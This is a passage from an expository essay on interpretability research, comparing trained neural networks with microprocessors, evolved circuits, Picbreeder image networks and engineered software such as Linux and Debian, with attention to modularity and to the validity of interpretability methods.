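Jonas and Kording conclude only that neuroscientists would fail to understand the chip "given the approaches they are currently taking", not that the chip is impossible to understand. They also discuss several objections to their own test.

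One limitation of "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" is that Jonas and Kording recorded the chip only while games were starting up. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play, and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for the controls. They agree that lesions would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as the same sum. They reply that neuroscientists have the same problem, because it is extremely difficult to get an animal to do something that uses only one kind of computation. That is a fair defence of the comparison with brains, but it is weaker for trained networks, because a researcher can give a network any input and repeat it exactly, as often as necessary. Even a short sentence, though, sets off many computations in a language model.

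Another objection is that a good neuroscientist would use these methods more skillfully. Jonas and Kording say they were testing naive use of the classic tools that graduate students learn, and they accept that newer tools might do better. They also mostly judged each method separately, whereas a careful laboratory would use one method to check another. The study is therefore good evidence that each method can mislead when used alone, but much weaker evidence about what an expert team could achieve by combining them.

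The most serious objection is that brains contain hundreds of types of neuron and many specialised areas, whereas the chip has one type of transistor and only a few modules. Tuning curves and lesions might therefore work better on brains. Jonas and Kording answer that brain areas look much less uniform on close inspection, and that a small, simple chip with no randomness should be easier to analyse. They also advise being sceptical about generalising from processors to brains.

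Their answer leaves out the fact that a trained network, unlike the chip, has no separate program. Everything specific to Donkey Kong is in the game's program, which the chip reads from memory, so a search for Donkey Kong transistors could never have succeeded. A network's weights hold both its general machinery and its particular knowledge, so some of its parts could be specific to one subject, and lesions could in principle find them.

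### Networks with a known answer

Interpretability researchers can run the same kind of check on a network whose mechanism they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that makes such networks. It translates a short, human-readable program into the weights of a Transformer that carries out the program's steps.

One example program for Tracr computes the share of letters so far that are x. For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each letter 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, giving 1, 0, 0, 1, and then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr turns the marking step into a block of units that works on each position separately, and the averaging step into an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. Each variable gets its own reserved place in the network's internal state.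 Of the 14 dimensions in this example, twelve hold information about the input, one holds the marks and one holds the running average, so anyone with the program knows what every part is for.

Networks like this are much tidier than trained ones. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the internal state into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its internal values no longer matched the original's. The original recorded each number's target position by switching on one of several slots, while the compressed version seemed to use a single value that rose with the position.

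Gradient descent changed part of a mechanism that people had designed, even though the training rewarded the compressed network for matching the original at every layer. Lindner and colleagues consider this a setback because the program no longer describes the compressed network exactly. They regard success on compiled networks as a "minimum bar" for an interpretability tool.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built more realistic test systems by training 86 small Transformers to contain known circuits. To train each network, they run it on one text, replace one component's output with its value from a second text, and make the same swap in the program that the network should follow. Training rewards the network if its answer after the swap matches the program's. In an earlier version of this method, components with no counterpart in the program could contribute to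 the answer undetected. Gupta and colleagues prevented this by swapping those components too and penalising any change in the answer.

They then used 16 of the networks to test five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which intervenes on connections and discards those that matter little, clearly beat subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components it can leave out. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Earlier tests, mostly against circuits worked out by hand, had found the two about equally good. A quicker method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients did poorly, but a refined version that averages several gradients did about as well as ACDC.

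The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made their networks. They trained them until every swap gave the right answer, which left very small gradients and probably handicapped the methods that depend on gradients. The intended circuits may also not be entirely correct, because some components outside them affected the output when the researchers set those components to zero instead of swapping in values from other texts. However, many researchers consider setting components to zero an unreliable test. Each network also performs only one small task, unlike a language model, which performs a great many.

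More recent benchmarks include ordinary trained models, whose workings nobody fully knows. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers both synthetic and ordinary models. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) says that MIB scores a method by keeping only the circuit the method proposes and measuring how much of the model's performance remains across a range of circuit sizes. One score measures how well the circuit performs, and the other measures how closely it matches the full model. The two scores can rank circuits differently, because a circuit might outperform the full model if it leaves out parts that interfered.

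Neither score compares the circuit with an independently known mechanism. A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still leave out parts the model uses, so *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes faithfulness (the circuit behaves like the model) from completeness (it includes everything the model uses for the task). The paper also notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity, and that success on synthetic networks may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

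Researchers also still test automatic methods against circuits found by hand. One popular test case is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that helps it complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to" with "Anna". In a simplified account, one component detects the repeated name, another passes on a signal to suppress it, and a third promotes the remaining names. *S^3martCirc* (2026) presents a new method and measures what percentage of this circuit's components it recovers when it may select 50, 100, 150 or 200 components. The paper calls the hand-found circuit the ground truth, but Gupta and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether it is the real one. A high score shows that an automatic method's results match those of careful human researchers, but both could have missed the same things.

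### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A tool should also find nothing when there is nothing to find. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes an early failure of this kind. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, such as a cat's ears. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of a network's weights with random numbers, and many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked convincing whether or not they reflected anything the network did.

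*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem affects much of the field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 places tested in an inactive brain should look significant by chance.

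That mistake is easy to correct, but *Dead Salmons* also describes cases that survive the correction. They involve probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read some property of a text from a network's internal activity. If a probe can tell whether a film review is positive, researchers may conclude that the network has learned to represent sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares each such result with the results of probes on 100 networks of the same design with random weights. The p-value, roughly the chance of doing this well if training had added nothing, is

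p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If three of the 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The test also works with fewer random networks, but p can fall below 0.05 only with at least 20.

The paper reports three experiments of this kind:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, did much better than guessing on 1,000 film reviews. None did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although the later layers were moving in that direction.
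- **Parts of speech.** Probes on BERT again did much better than a simple baseline at telling nouns from verbs and so on. Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin.
- **Geography.** The authors predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia-160m, another small language model. The numbers that the model assigns to each word before any processing already gave an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than that.

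Random networks do well because the words carry much of the information. A review that contains "dreadful" is probably negative, and random layers scramble that information without destroying it. For a similar reason, a fitted read-out could forecast a signal from the randomly wired units in Frank's reservoir networks. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, not that the network has a part for handling it. The geography result is more encouraging because training added something that the random layers lacked.

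The same paper reviews similar findings for other tools. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many separate features, find apparently interpretable features in random Transformers. Intervening on a network should provide stronger evidence, but some methods that do this can also produce explanations of random networks.

A comparison with random networks removes only some errors, because a real mechanism can also have several incompatible explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A system copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. An investigator gets the right output every time by keeping A and setting B to zero, keeping B and setting A to zero, or keeping both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since A alone and B alone are equally small. The investigator needs a further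 test, such as setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The real system outputs 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0. The same test with B rules out the explanation that includes only A.

The right experiment was obvious in this example, but in a large network, backup routes may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which behaviour they want to explain, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they measure error. They should also report how uncertain the result is, compare it with suitable random or altered networks, and list all the explanations that fit equally well. Much of this takes little computing, and some comparisons need no more than running the network once. The authors exempt exploratory work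 meant to generate hypotheses. They also think that people who believe each network has one true algorithm should welcome the proposal, because they need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

The proposal seems sound, but it is easier to follow for a probe than for a circuit in a large model, where it may be impossible to list every explanation that fits.

### Rules of inference from neuroscience

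Neuroscientists have had longer than researchers who study artificial neural networks to learn which conclusions their experiments support. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on that experience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* to set out principles for studying these networks. The most general is that every finding depends partly on how researchers measured it, so the choice of measurement is part of the evidence.

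They also advise researchers to treat the choice to study single units, groups or circuits as a hypothesis. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, scientists excluded the neurons that responded selectively to features of a task. They could still read those features from the combined activity of the remaining neurons, which they would have missed by looking only for selective ones.

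Another principle is to distinguish the information a system contains from the information it uses. Researchers can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. The probes in *Dead Salmons* raise the same issue. Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing the information to see whether later processing changes as expected.

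Even a successful intervention may not reveal what a part does. When scientists suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down immediately, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song eventually recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts regions downstream, so it exaggerates what the silenced region contributes. Ablations in language models can be hard to interpret for a related reason, since other components can partly compensate for them. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what operation a part performs and to predict what an intervention should change, where and when, and what should stay the same. The supposed Donkey Kong transistors would have failed that test because nobody could have named an operation specific to the game.

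Knowing what each part does is not enough to explain how the parts work together. Before a delayed movement, mice show preparatory activity in both halves of the brain. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Evidently, either side can maintain the plan and help restore the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown whether the other was responsible for the recovery.

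The last principle is to repeat the analysis under other conditions and see what stays the same. Sometimes the components that carry out a task change during training while the overall algorithm remains similar, and then the algorithm is the better thing to explain.

These principles mostly help researchers reject bad explanations, and Hu and colleagues do not test them on a system with a known mechanism. Researchers who applied them to the processor would have rejected the idea of Donkey Kong transistors, but would not necessarily have found the adder. Jonas and Kording thought better theory would have helped most with finding it, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

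Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) give an example from speech research in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. Scientists had long known which brain circuits are involved in processing speech, but their understanding of what those circuits do improved greatly once they had proposed specific steps that the brain might be computing. Researchers can read the steps of a compiled Transformer from its program, but they have to guess those of a trained network from its task, and the network may perform the task in a different way.

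## Circuits and networks produced by artificial evolution

Artificial evolution tests the argument from origin more directly, because an experimenter can change how a system is produced while keeping its material or task the same. Two well-known experiments had opposite results. In one, evolution produced a circuit on an ordinary chip that was far more tangled than an engineer would design. In the other, small networks that generate pictures had a much tidier internal structure when they were evolved than when they were trained by gradient descent.

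### A circuit that nobody designed

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson reported the first circuit evolved directly on a reconfigurable chip. The chip is a grid of cells, and settings in its memory determine which logical operation each cell performs and how it connects to its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, specified the whole circuit.

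The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the signal against a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts about 100,000 times as long, and many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by roughly

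score = |average output during 1 kHz − average output during 10 kHz|

with a small correction so that a circuit that merely copied its input scored zero. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 strings were offspring of the current ones, with high scorers more likely to be parents. Many combined pieces of two parents, and each had 2.7 random changes on average. An earlier scoring rule had checked only whether the output counted as a logical 1 or 0. It failed, and Thompson stresses that evolution needs a path of very small improvements.

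No circuit in the first generation could do the task. By generation 650, the best one kept its output high most of the time for the 1 kHz tone but still mostly copied the 10 kHz tone. As the circuits improved, they produced waveforms that Thompson says would look "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. By generation 3,500, only rare spikes remained in the output, and these disappeared by about generation 4,100. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

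The waveforms looked absurd because the cells were not working as logic gates. Designers intend each cell's output to be fully on or fully off, but its transistors can also take values in between. The scoring rule did not require outputs to be fully on or off, so evolution could use any behaviour the silicon had.

Thompson then traced the wires to find which parts of the circuit mattered. Only about half of the wires and cells had a wired path to the output. Next, he held cells at constant values and left each one fixed if the circuit still worked just as well. This reduced the circuit to 32 cells, a few of which had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these badly damaged the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. Some other cells had such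 small individual effects that his automatic test missed them, but fixing all of these cells together noticeably harmed performance.

The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range of laboratory temperatures during the run, but faltered when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip, the previous best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score. Another member of the population was almost perfect there, and further evolution restored full performance within 100 generations.

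Thompson was not surprised that the layout lacked modules, because nothing in the experiment favoured them. The experiment therefore supports the argument from origin and is a counterexample to any strong reading of Simon's case that evolution favours separable parts.

A trained network is easier to study than this chip in one important way. Its units can influence each other only through the connections and operations in its code and weights, whereas a cell on the chip can matter without being connected. Anyone with the network's file can run an almost exact copy on another computer.

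### What the analysts could still establish

In 1999, Thompson and Paul Layzell tried to find out how the circuit worked. They warned that an evolved system may not divide into parts with distinct functions, and asked more specific questions, such as whether the circuit could safely run for years. Evolution had tested each candidate for only a few seconds, too short a time to reveal a circuit that behaved well for a month and then changed permanently.

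They began by treating the cells as ordinary logic gates, though they knew this was only partly right. The diagram had three parts, A, B and C, with several loops that a signal could circulate through. Whenever the input was high, the loops in A and B broke open and their gates settled to fixed values within 20 nanoseconds. Part C was a loop that held the output steady.

This made the circuit's success puzzling. The output changed only after the input dropped from high to low, and it reached the right value within 200 nanoseconds. By then the circuit had somehow registered whether the input had been high for 0.05 or 0.5 milliseconds, although it had been inactive for nearly all of that time. Thompson and Layzell found that the chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse, and they found no activity when they probed the loops. They also built a detector for pulses too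 brief to observe directly, and it detected none. Neither a computer simulation nor a version they built from separate chips reproduced the circuit's behaviour.

They found it helpful to study an evolutionary ancestor, the first circuit in the run that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed, even though the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutation that separated them had changed only physical details, such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use.

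The same two-speed oscillation occurred in part A of the final circuit. Parts B and C use the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation to produce a steady output, and Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well enough to simulate it. The stage depends on precise delays in the signals from A, which explains why the unconnected cells matter. They all lie on or beside the path of those signals, and disturbing them had much the same effect as changing the delays in the simulation.

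The researchers could not explain how the length of a pulse sets the starting state of part A, which is the part of the mechanism that measures time. They guessed that an electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip during the pulse.

Even so, they could argue that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely. While a tone is playing, the input goes high at least a thousand times a second, and each time the whole circuit returns to the same stable logical state. An unusual state therefore has almost no time to develop into a lasting fault. This argument relies on one fact about the whole circuit and doesn't require an explanation of the timing mechanism, so an investigator can sometimes answer a safety question about a system without fully understanding it. Such a fact would be harder to find for a language model, which receives an enormous variety of inputs, than for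 this circuit, which received two.

### An evolved skull and its trained copy

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared evolved and trained networks that produce exactly the same output. Each network generates a single picture. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running it for every pixel produces the whole picture. Researchers can also plot any internal unit's value at every pixel, which gives each unit its own picture.

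Such a network can represent symmetry very compactly. If an early unit computes 2e^(−x²) − 1, its output is about 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Any later unit that gets its information about x only from this one must therefore have the same output at mirror-image points on the left and right.

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then made offspring by changing weights and occasionally adding units or connections, so networks started small and grew. Visitors could publish a result for others to breed from. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

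Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into standard layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same layout random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull picture. The two pictures look identical, so the networks behave alike on essentially every input they receive.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Inside the trained copy, the patterns form an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output.

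The paper calls the copy's internal organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because one idea is split into disconnected pieces. For example, separate computations produce the left and right sides of a symmetric face. It is also entangled, because things that should vary independently affect each other, so changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the foliage behind it. Fracture resembles degeneracy, since different parts do the same job, while entanglement is a failure of functional decomposition. The opposite of both is a "unified factored representation", in which the network represents each regularity once and keeps unrelated ones separate.

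Kumar and colleagues tested this by gradually changing one weight at a time and redrawing the picture, which they call a weight sweep. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. In an evolved picture of an apple, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained copies mostly smear or break the picture. Kumar and colleagues selected the best sweeps for each network, but they also published all the others.

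The copy might be as orderly in combinations of units as the original is in single ones. The researchers re-expressed each layer of the copy in terms of the main patterns in its activity, but this made the layers only slightly more orderly. They also varied random combinations of weights, and again the evolved skull changed in meaningful ways while the copied skull lost its shape. These tests don't cover every possible combination, but they make a hidden order in the copy unlikely.

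The evolved skull network is tidier than its trained copy, the opposite of what Thompson's chip would suggest. If trained networks were tangled because they resemble evolved things, the evolved network should have been at least as tangled as the copy.

### Whether the tidiness came from evolution

Picbreeder differs from an ordinary training run in several ways besides using mutations. Nobody set out to make a skull. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry long before anything like a face, and later pictures inherited that symmetry. People also tend to pick pictures with interesting offspring, which indirectly favours networks whose weights control meaningful features.

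In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues discuss, Woolley and Stanley (2011) separated some of these differences. They ran NEAT without human choosers and made particular Picbreeder pictures the explicit target. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals, so replacing free exploration with a fixed goal was enough to produce bloated networks, even with the same algorithm and pictures. Kumar and colleagues therefore think the open-ended search may matter more than NEAT itself. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rebuilt Picbreeder in which AI models that handle both images and text choose the pictures, which should make it easier to vary one condition at a time.

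Gradient descent can also produce tidier networks when training includes a second objective. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to do a task and another to compress and then reconstruct the first network's internal activity. The first network also had to keep its activity easy to reconstruct, which favours regular patterns. On a Picbreeder butterfly, its units followed the butterfly's structure much better than after ordinary training.

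They also tried the method on a small Transformer that learned division modulo 97, where 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Such networks often memorise their training examples quickly and only much later start to solve new ones. In one ordinary run, memorising took under 1,000 steps and solving new problems took about 79,000. With the extra network, the typical run learned to solve new problems in about a twelfth as many steps. That count covers only the Transformer's own training, but the result suggests that regular internal patterns help a network to generalise.

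Architecture also matters. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) kept the skull network's wiring pattern, randomised its other weights and trained it by gradient descent. Some units became symmetric, but training never recovered the original solution. The researchers had more success when they repeatedly removed one of any two units with nearly the same pattern and retrained the network. In one case, this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard ways of cutting networks to the same size produced no comparable order, so the choice of connections mattered more than their number.

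Do and colleagues scored a network by slightly changing each remaining weight and using an AI model to check whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The three standard methods scored zero, while their own method scored at least 5 per cent on every picture and more with better optimisers. The score also peaked at a particular number of layers, which differed from picture to picture. The measure is rough because a change that leaves the skull recognisable may not do anything meaningful. The tidy structure also disappeared when one network had to produce three pictures, which is a more worrying result for larger networks.

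*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, by Lehman and Stanley (2026), who co-wrote the original paper, tests whether the internal difference has practical consequences. They retrained skull networks using only the pixels around the mouth. Over 30 cycles, the mouth in the target picture gradually opened and closed again. The rest of the face stayed intact in the evolved network but steadily degraded in the gradient-trained networks, even though the researchers had searched for the best training settings for those networks.

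The advantage has limits, as all the networks forgot badly when the new target was a skull with an X painted over one side, which fits nothing in the evolved network's organisation. Most of the targets also came from weight sweeps of the evolved network, which could have favoured it, so Lehman and Stanley had an image-editing model create some new ones. The evolved network still forgot less, although not every target they tried worked equally well. They also found that adding spare units to the evolved network made it forget more. Their explanation is that retraining turns the spare units into new, disorganised routes to the same output.

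### Signs of fracture in language models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. In one of their examples, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three tries but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. These results don't establish how either model adds internally. A model with a single adding mechanism might fail to use it for birds, and a model with many separate ones might still get every sum right, just as the network trained to reproduce the skull image gets every pixel right.

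Howe and Wingate (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. Language models handle text as numbered pieces called tokens. Howe and Wingate encoded ordinary English web text in up to eight separate sets of tokens, so that "apple" might be token 500 in one set and token 16,500 in another. The grammar and facts are the same in every set, so a network that linked the sets could learn them once.

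Gradient descent mostly failed to connect matching tokens in different sets. With eight token sets, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many steps to reach the same accuracy as it did with one. Models with eight sets also stopped improving at a worse level at all six sizes, from about 1 million to 1 billion parameters. Yet a shared solution exists, since the disadvantage disappeared when matching tokens started with the same values in every set, and it did not return during training.

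Models shown the same passage in two token sets quickly learned to translate, but surprisingly, when there were only two sets in total, this did not unify the rest of their knowledge. With eight sets it did help once there were enough paired passages, and the same happened in the largest model. More variety can therefore push a network towards a unified solution, as Kumar and colleagues hoped, but it does not do so reliably. Separate token sets are a deliberately harsh test, because real languages share names, numbers and many word pieces. Howe and Wingate found partial sharing in small models trained on several real languages.

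Some evidence also comes from somewhat larger models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested variants of single tasks, including the one in which a model must work out that Ben gave the bag to Anna. In models such as Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, a circuit found on one variant often failed to account for the model's behaviour on another. Fracture would produce this result, but so would a search method that found only part of a shared mechanism each time, so this is weaker evidence than the token experiment.

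### What makes a search produce modules

Modularity has a standard measure, which helps in comparing experiments. For a given division of a network into groups,

Q = share of connections that fall within groups − share expected by chance

If a network is divided into two equally connected groups, half its connections would fall within groups by chance, on average. If eight out of ten do, Q is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Researchers normally report Q for the division that gives the highest value.

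The forum post *Evolution of Modularity* describes the puzzle that motivated much of this work. Organisms are visibly modular, but simulated evolution usually produces tangled designs. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that this happens because the goals in such simulations are too constant. They evolved logic circuits with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W. Under one goal, the output should be on if exactly one of X and Y is on and exactly one of Z and W is on. Under the other, it should be on if at least one of these conditions is met. The circuits came out tangled when the goal stayed fixed. When it switched every 20 generations, they developed one part for X and Y, another for Z and W, and a third that combined the results.

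A circuit built like this can adapt to each switch by changing only its last part, whereas a tangled one may need many changes at once. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later found the same effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, and noted that goals which vary in this way can speed up evolution dramatically. The goals must share sub-problems, though, and even partly constant goals are not always enough. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated hosts evolved against parasites with alternating targets, and modularity did not increase under any settings, even when only half the genes were involved in the contest.

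Modularity can also evolve without changing goals. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks for one fixed task, which was to detect whether there was an object on both sides of an eight-pixel image, with four pixels on each side. After 25,000 generations of selection for performance alone, the modularity score Q was typically about 0.18. When selection also penalised connections, it was about 0.42. For two equal groups, these scores would mean that 68 and 92 per cent of connections fell within groups. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that the networks selected for performance alone were slow to adapt to new environments.

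The task could be split neatly in both cases, so a task with separable parts does not by itself produce a network with separable parts. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found the same for modules made of smaller modules. These evolved only when selection penalized connections, even though the task was hierarchical. Such a penalty is realistic for brains, where every connection uses space and energy.

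The form of the mutations can affect whether networks evolve modules. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that multiply the strength of an interaction with mutations that add to it. Multiplying a strength of 0.01 by a number between 0.9 and 1.1 leaves it close to zero, so weak connections tend to stay weak. Adding a number between −0.1 and 0.1 can make the same connection ten times as strong in one step. When the goals had certain inputs affect only certain outputs, networks evolved modules under multiplicative mutations but not under additive ones.

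These results explain why Thompson's chip and the Picbreeder skull differ so much, although both evolved. Thompson's run had one fixed goal, did not penalize connections, and made all 100 cells available from the start. Picbreeder had no fixed goal and began with small networks that grew gradually.

Ordinary training is more like Thompson's run. The whole network is present from the first step, and most training penalizes extra connections little or not at all. Gradient descent also adds to weights instead of multiplying them. A language model does face many tasks with shared sub-problems, but training usually mixes the tasks together and rewards average performance, instead of alternating between tasks as Kashtan and Alon did. On this evidence, we should expect trained networks to have tangled internal structure by default, for reasons that have little to do with whether they count as evolved.

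Engineers control most of these conditions, and some have trained networks to have few connections. The conditions also only make a readable network more or less likely. Frank's small circuit for predicting a signal had a fixed goal and ordinary gradient training, but a person could still read the rule it learned.

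## Engineered software studied as if it were a natural object

Some large programs are now old and complicated enough for researchers to study them much as biologists study organisms. Their findings support only part of the view that software is modular, easy to break and easy to inspect. People who call a trained network "grown" usually have this view in mind when they contrast it with software.

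### A bacterium and an operating system

In *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems*, Yan and colleagues (2010) compared the control networks of the bacterium *E. coli* and Linux, an operating system written by thousands of programmers. In the bacterium's network, an arrow runs from one gene to another if the first makes a protein that switches the second on or off. In the Linux network, which programmers call a call graph, an arrow runs from one function (a named block of code that does a particular job) to any other function that it calls, or sets running.

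*Linux Versus E. coli* (Zimmer, 2010) describes how researchers sorted the networks of *E. coli* genes and Linux functions into three levels. Master regulators control other parts but nothing controls them, workhorses control nothing, and middle managers come in between. More than 95 per cent of the *E. coli* genes are workhorses, whereas over 80 per cent of the 12,391 Linux functions are in the upper two levels. So in the bacterium a few regulators control many specialised genes, while in Linux many routines share a small set of generic ones.

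Modules overlap when they share components. If a module is everything that one master regulator controls, directly or through others, then 80 per cent of Linux modules overlap, compared with 5 per cent in *E. coli*. By this measure, the evolved system is far more modular than the engineered one.

Mark Gerstein, the study's senior author, gives the reason in *Scientists Explain Why Computers Crash But We Don't* (2010). Programmers save time and money by building on existing routines. But even a simple update to a generic routine can disrupt everything that uses it, so they have to keep adjusting these routines. A bacterium has no programmer to make such adjustments, and a random mutation in a widely shared part could kill it.

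The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. *E. coli* has generic parts too, since ribosomes build all its proteins, and most of its metabolism runs through the dozen common chemicals that Frank describes. A map of which genes switch others on or off leaves out these dependencies, while a call graph includes calls to generic functions. Zimmer adds that a typical human gene has many switches, so the human network may turn out to look more like Linux.

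A network's shape is also only indirect evidence of how it responds to damage. In *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network*, Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela (2020) simulated damage in Debian, an operating system that bundles Linux with thousands of other programs. Debian comes in packages, many of which need other packages to work. The researchers deleted a random package, then everything that depended on it, and so on until the failures stopped. Over 14 releases, the average share of the system lost this way fell, even though programmers were reusing more packages, with the average package depending on 1.5 others in early releases and about 4.75 in later ones. The modularity score Q also rose, from 0.5 to about 0.7 over the last six releases.

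Some of the gain in robustness may just reflect growth, because a failure of a given size disables a smaller share of a larger system. Large cascades became relatively more common. Still, reuse and modularity can evidently increase together. Debian also offers different packages for the same role, such as the web browsers Firefox and Konqueror, so degeneracy is not unique to evolved systems.

A shared function can still be easy to understand. If file handling, networking and graphics all depend on a function that reserves a block of memory, disabling it would break all three and reveal little about its job, but a programmer could see what it does by reading it. Although overlap in a call graph predicts reasonably well how far damage will spread, it is a poor guide to how readable the parts are.

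### Random changes to working code

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, tested whether software is as brittle as people think. They took 22 programs, from short sorting routines to web servers, and made random changes of three kinds: copying a piece of code to another place, deleting a piece, or swapping two pieces. They changed both the source code that programmers write and the low-level instructions that a compiler makes from it. For each kind of change they made at least 200 altered versions, or mutants, of each program, and calculated

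mutational robustness = mutants that compile and pass every test / all mutants

On average, 36.8 per cent of the mutants passed. The researchers changed only code that the tests ran, so unused code can't explain the result.

Weak tests might explain some of the survival, because a mutant can pass if no test checks what the mutation broke. The survival rate was 26.7 per cent for the sorting programs, whose tests ran every instruction, and 29.8 per cent for four benchmark programs with thousands of tests each. For ordinary software it was 43.7 per cent. Schulte and colleagues regard this as relatively little variation, but it suggests that poor testing accounts for a fair part of the survival in ordinary software. When they tested one sorting program only for whether it ran without crashing, 84.8 per cent of its mutants passed. A single program's survival rate can depend heavily on the choice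 of tests. For an audio encoder, 22 per cent of low-level mutants passed one set of 10 tests and 72 per cent passed another set of 40.

Still, much of the robustness is real. The researchers examined 35 surviving mutants of the sorting program by hand, and all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal values in ways that didn't matter, and six did unnecessary work. Similarly, a program that sorts the left part of a list and then the right part gives the same result if someone swaps the steps. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) describes a similar experiment on programs in another language, Java, and also concludes that this robustness is an inherent property of software.

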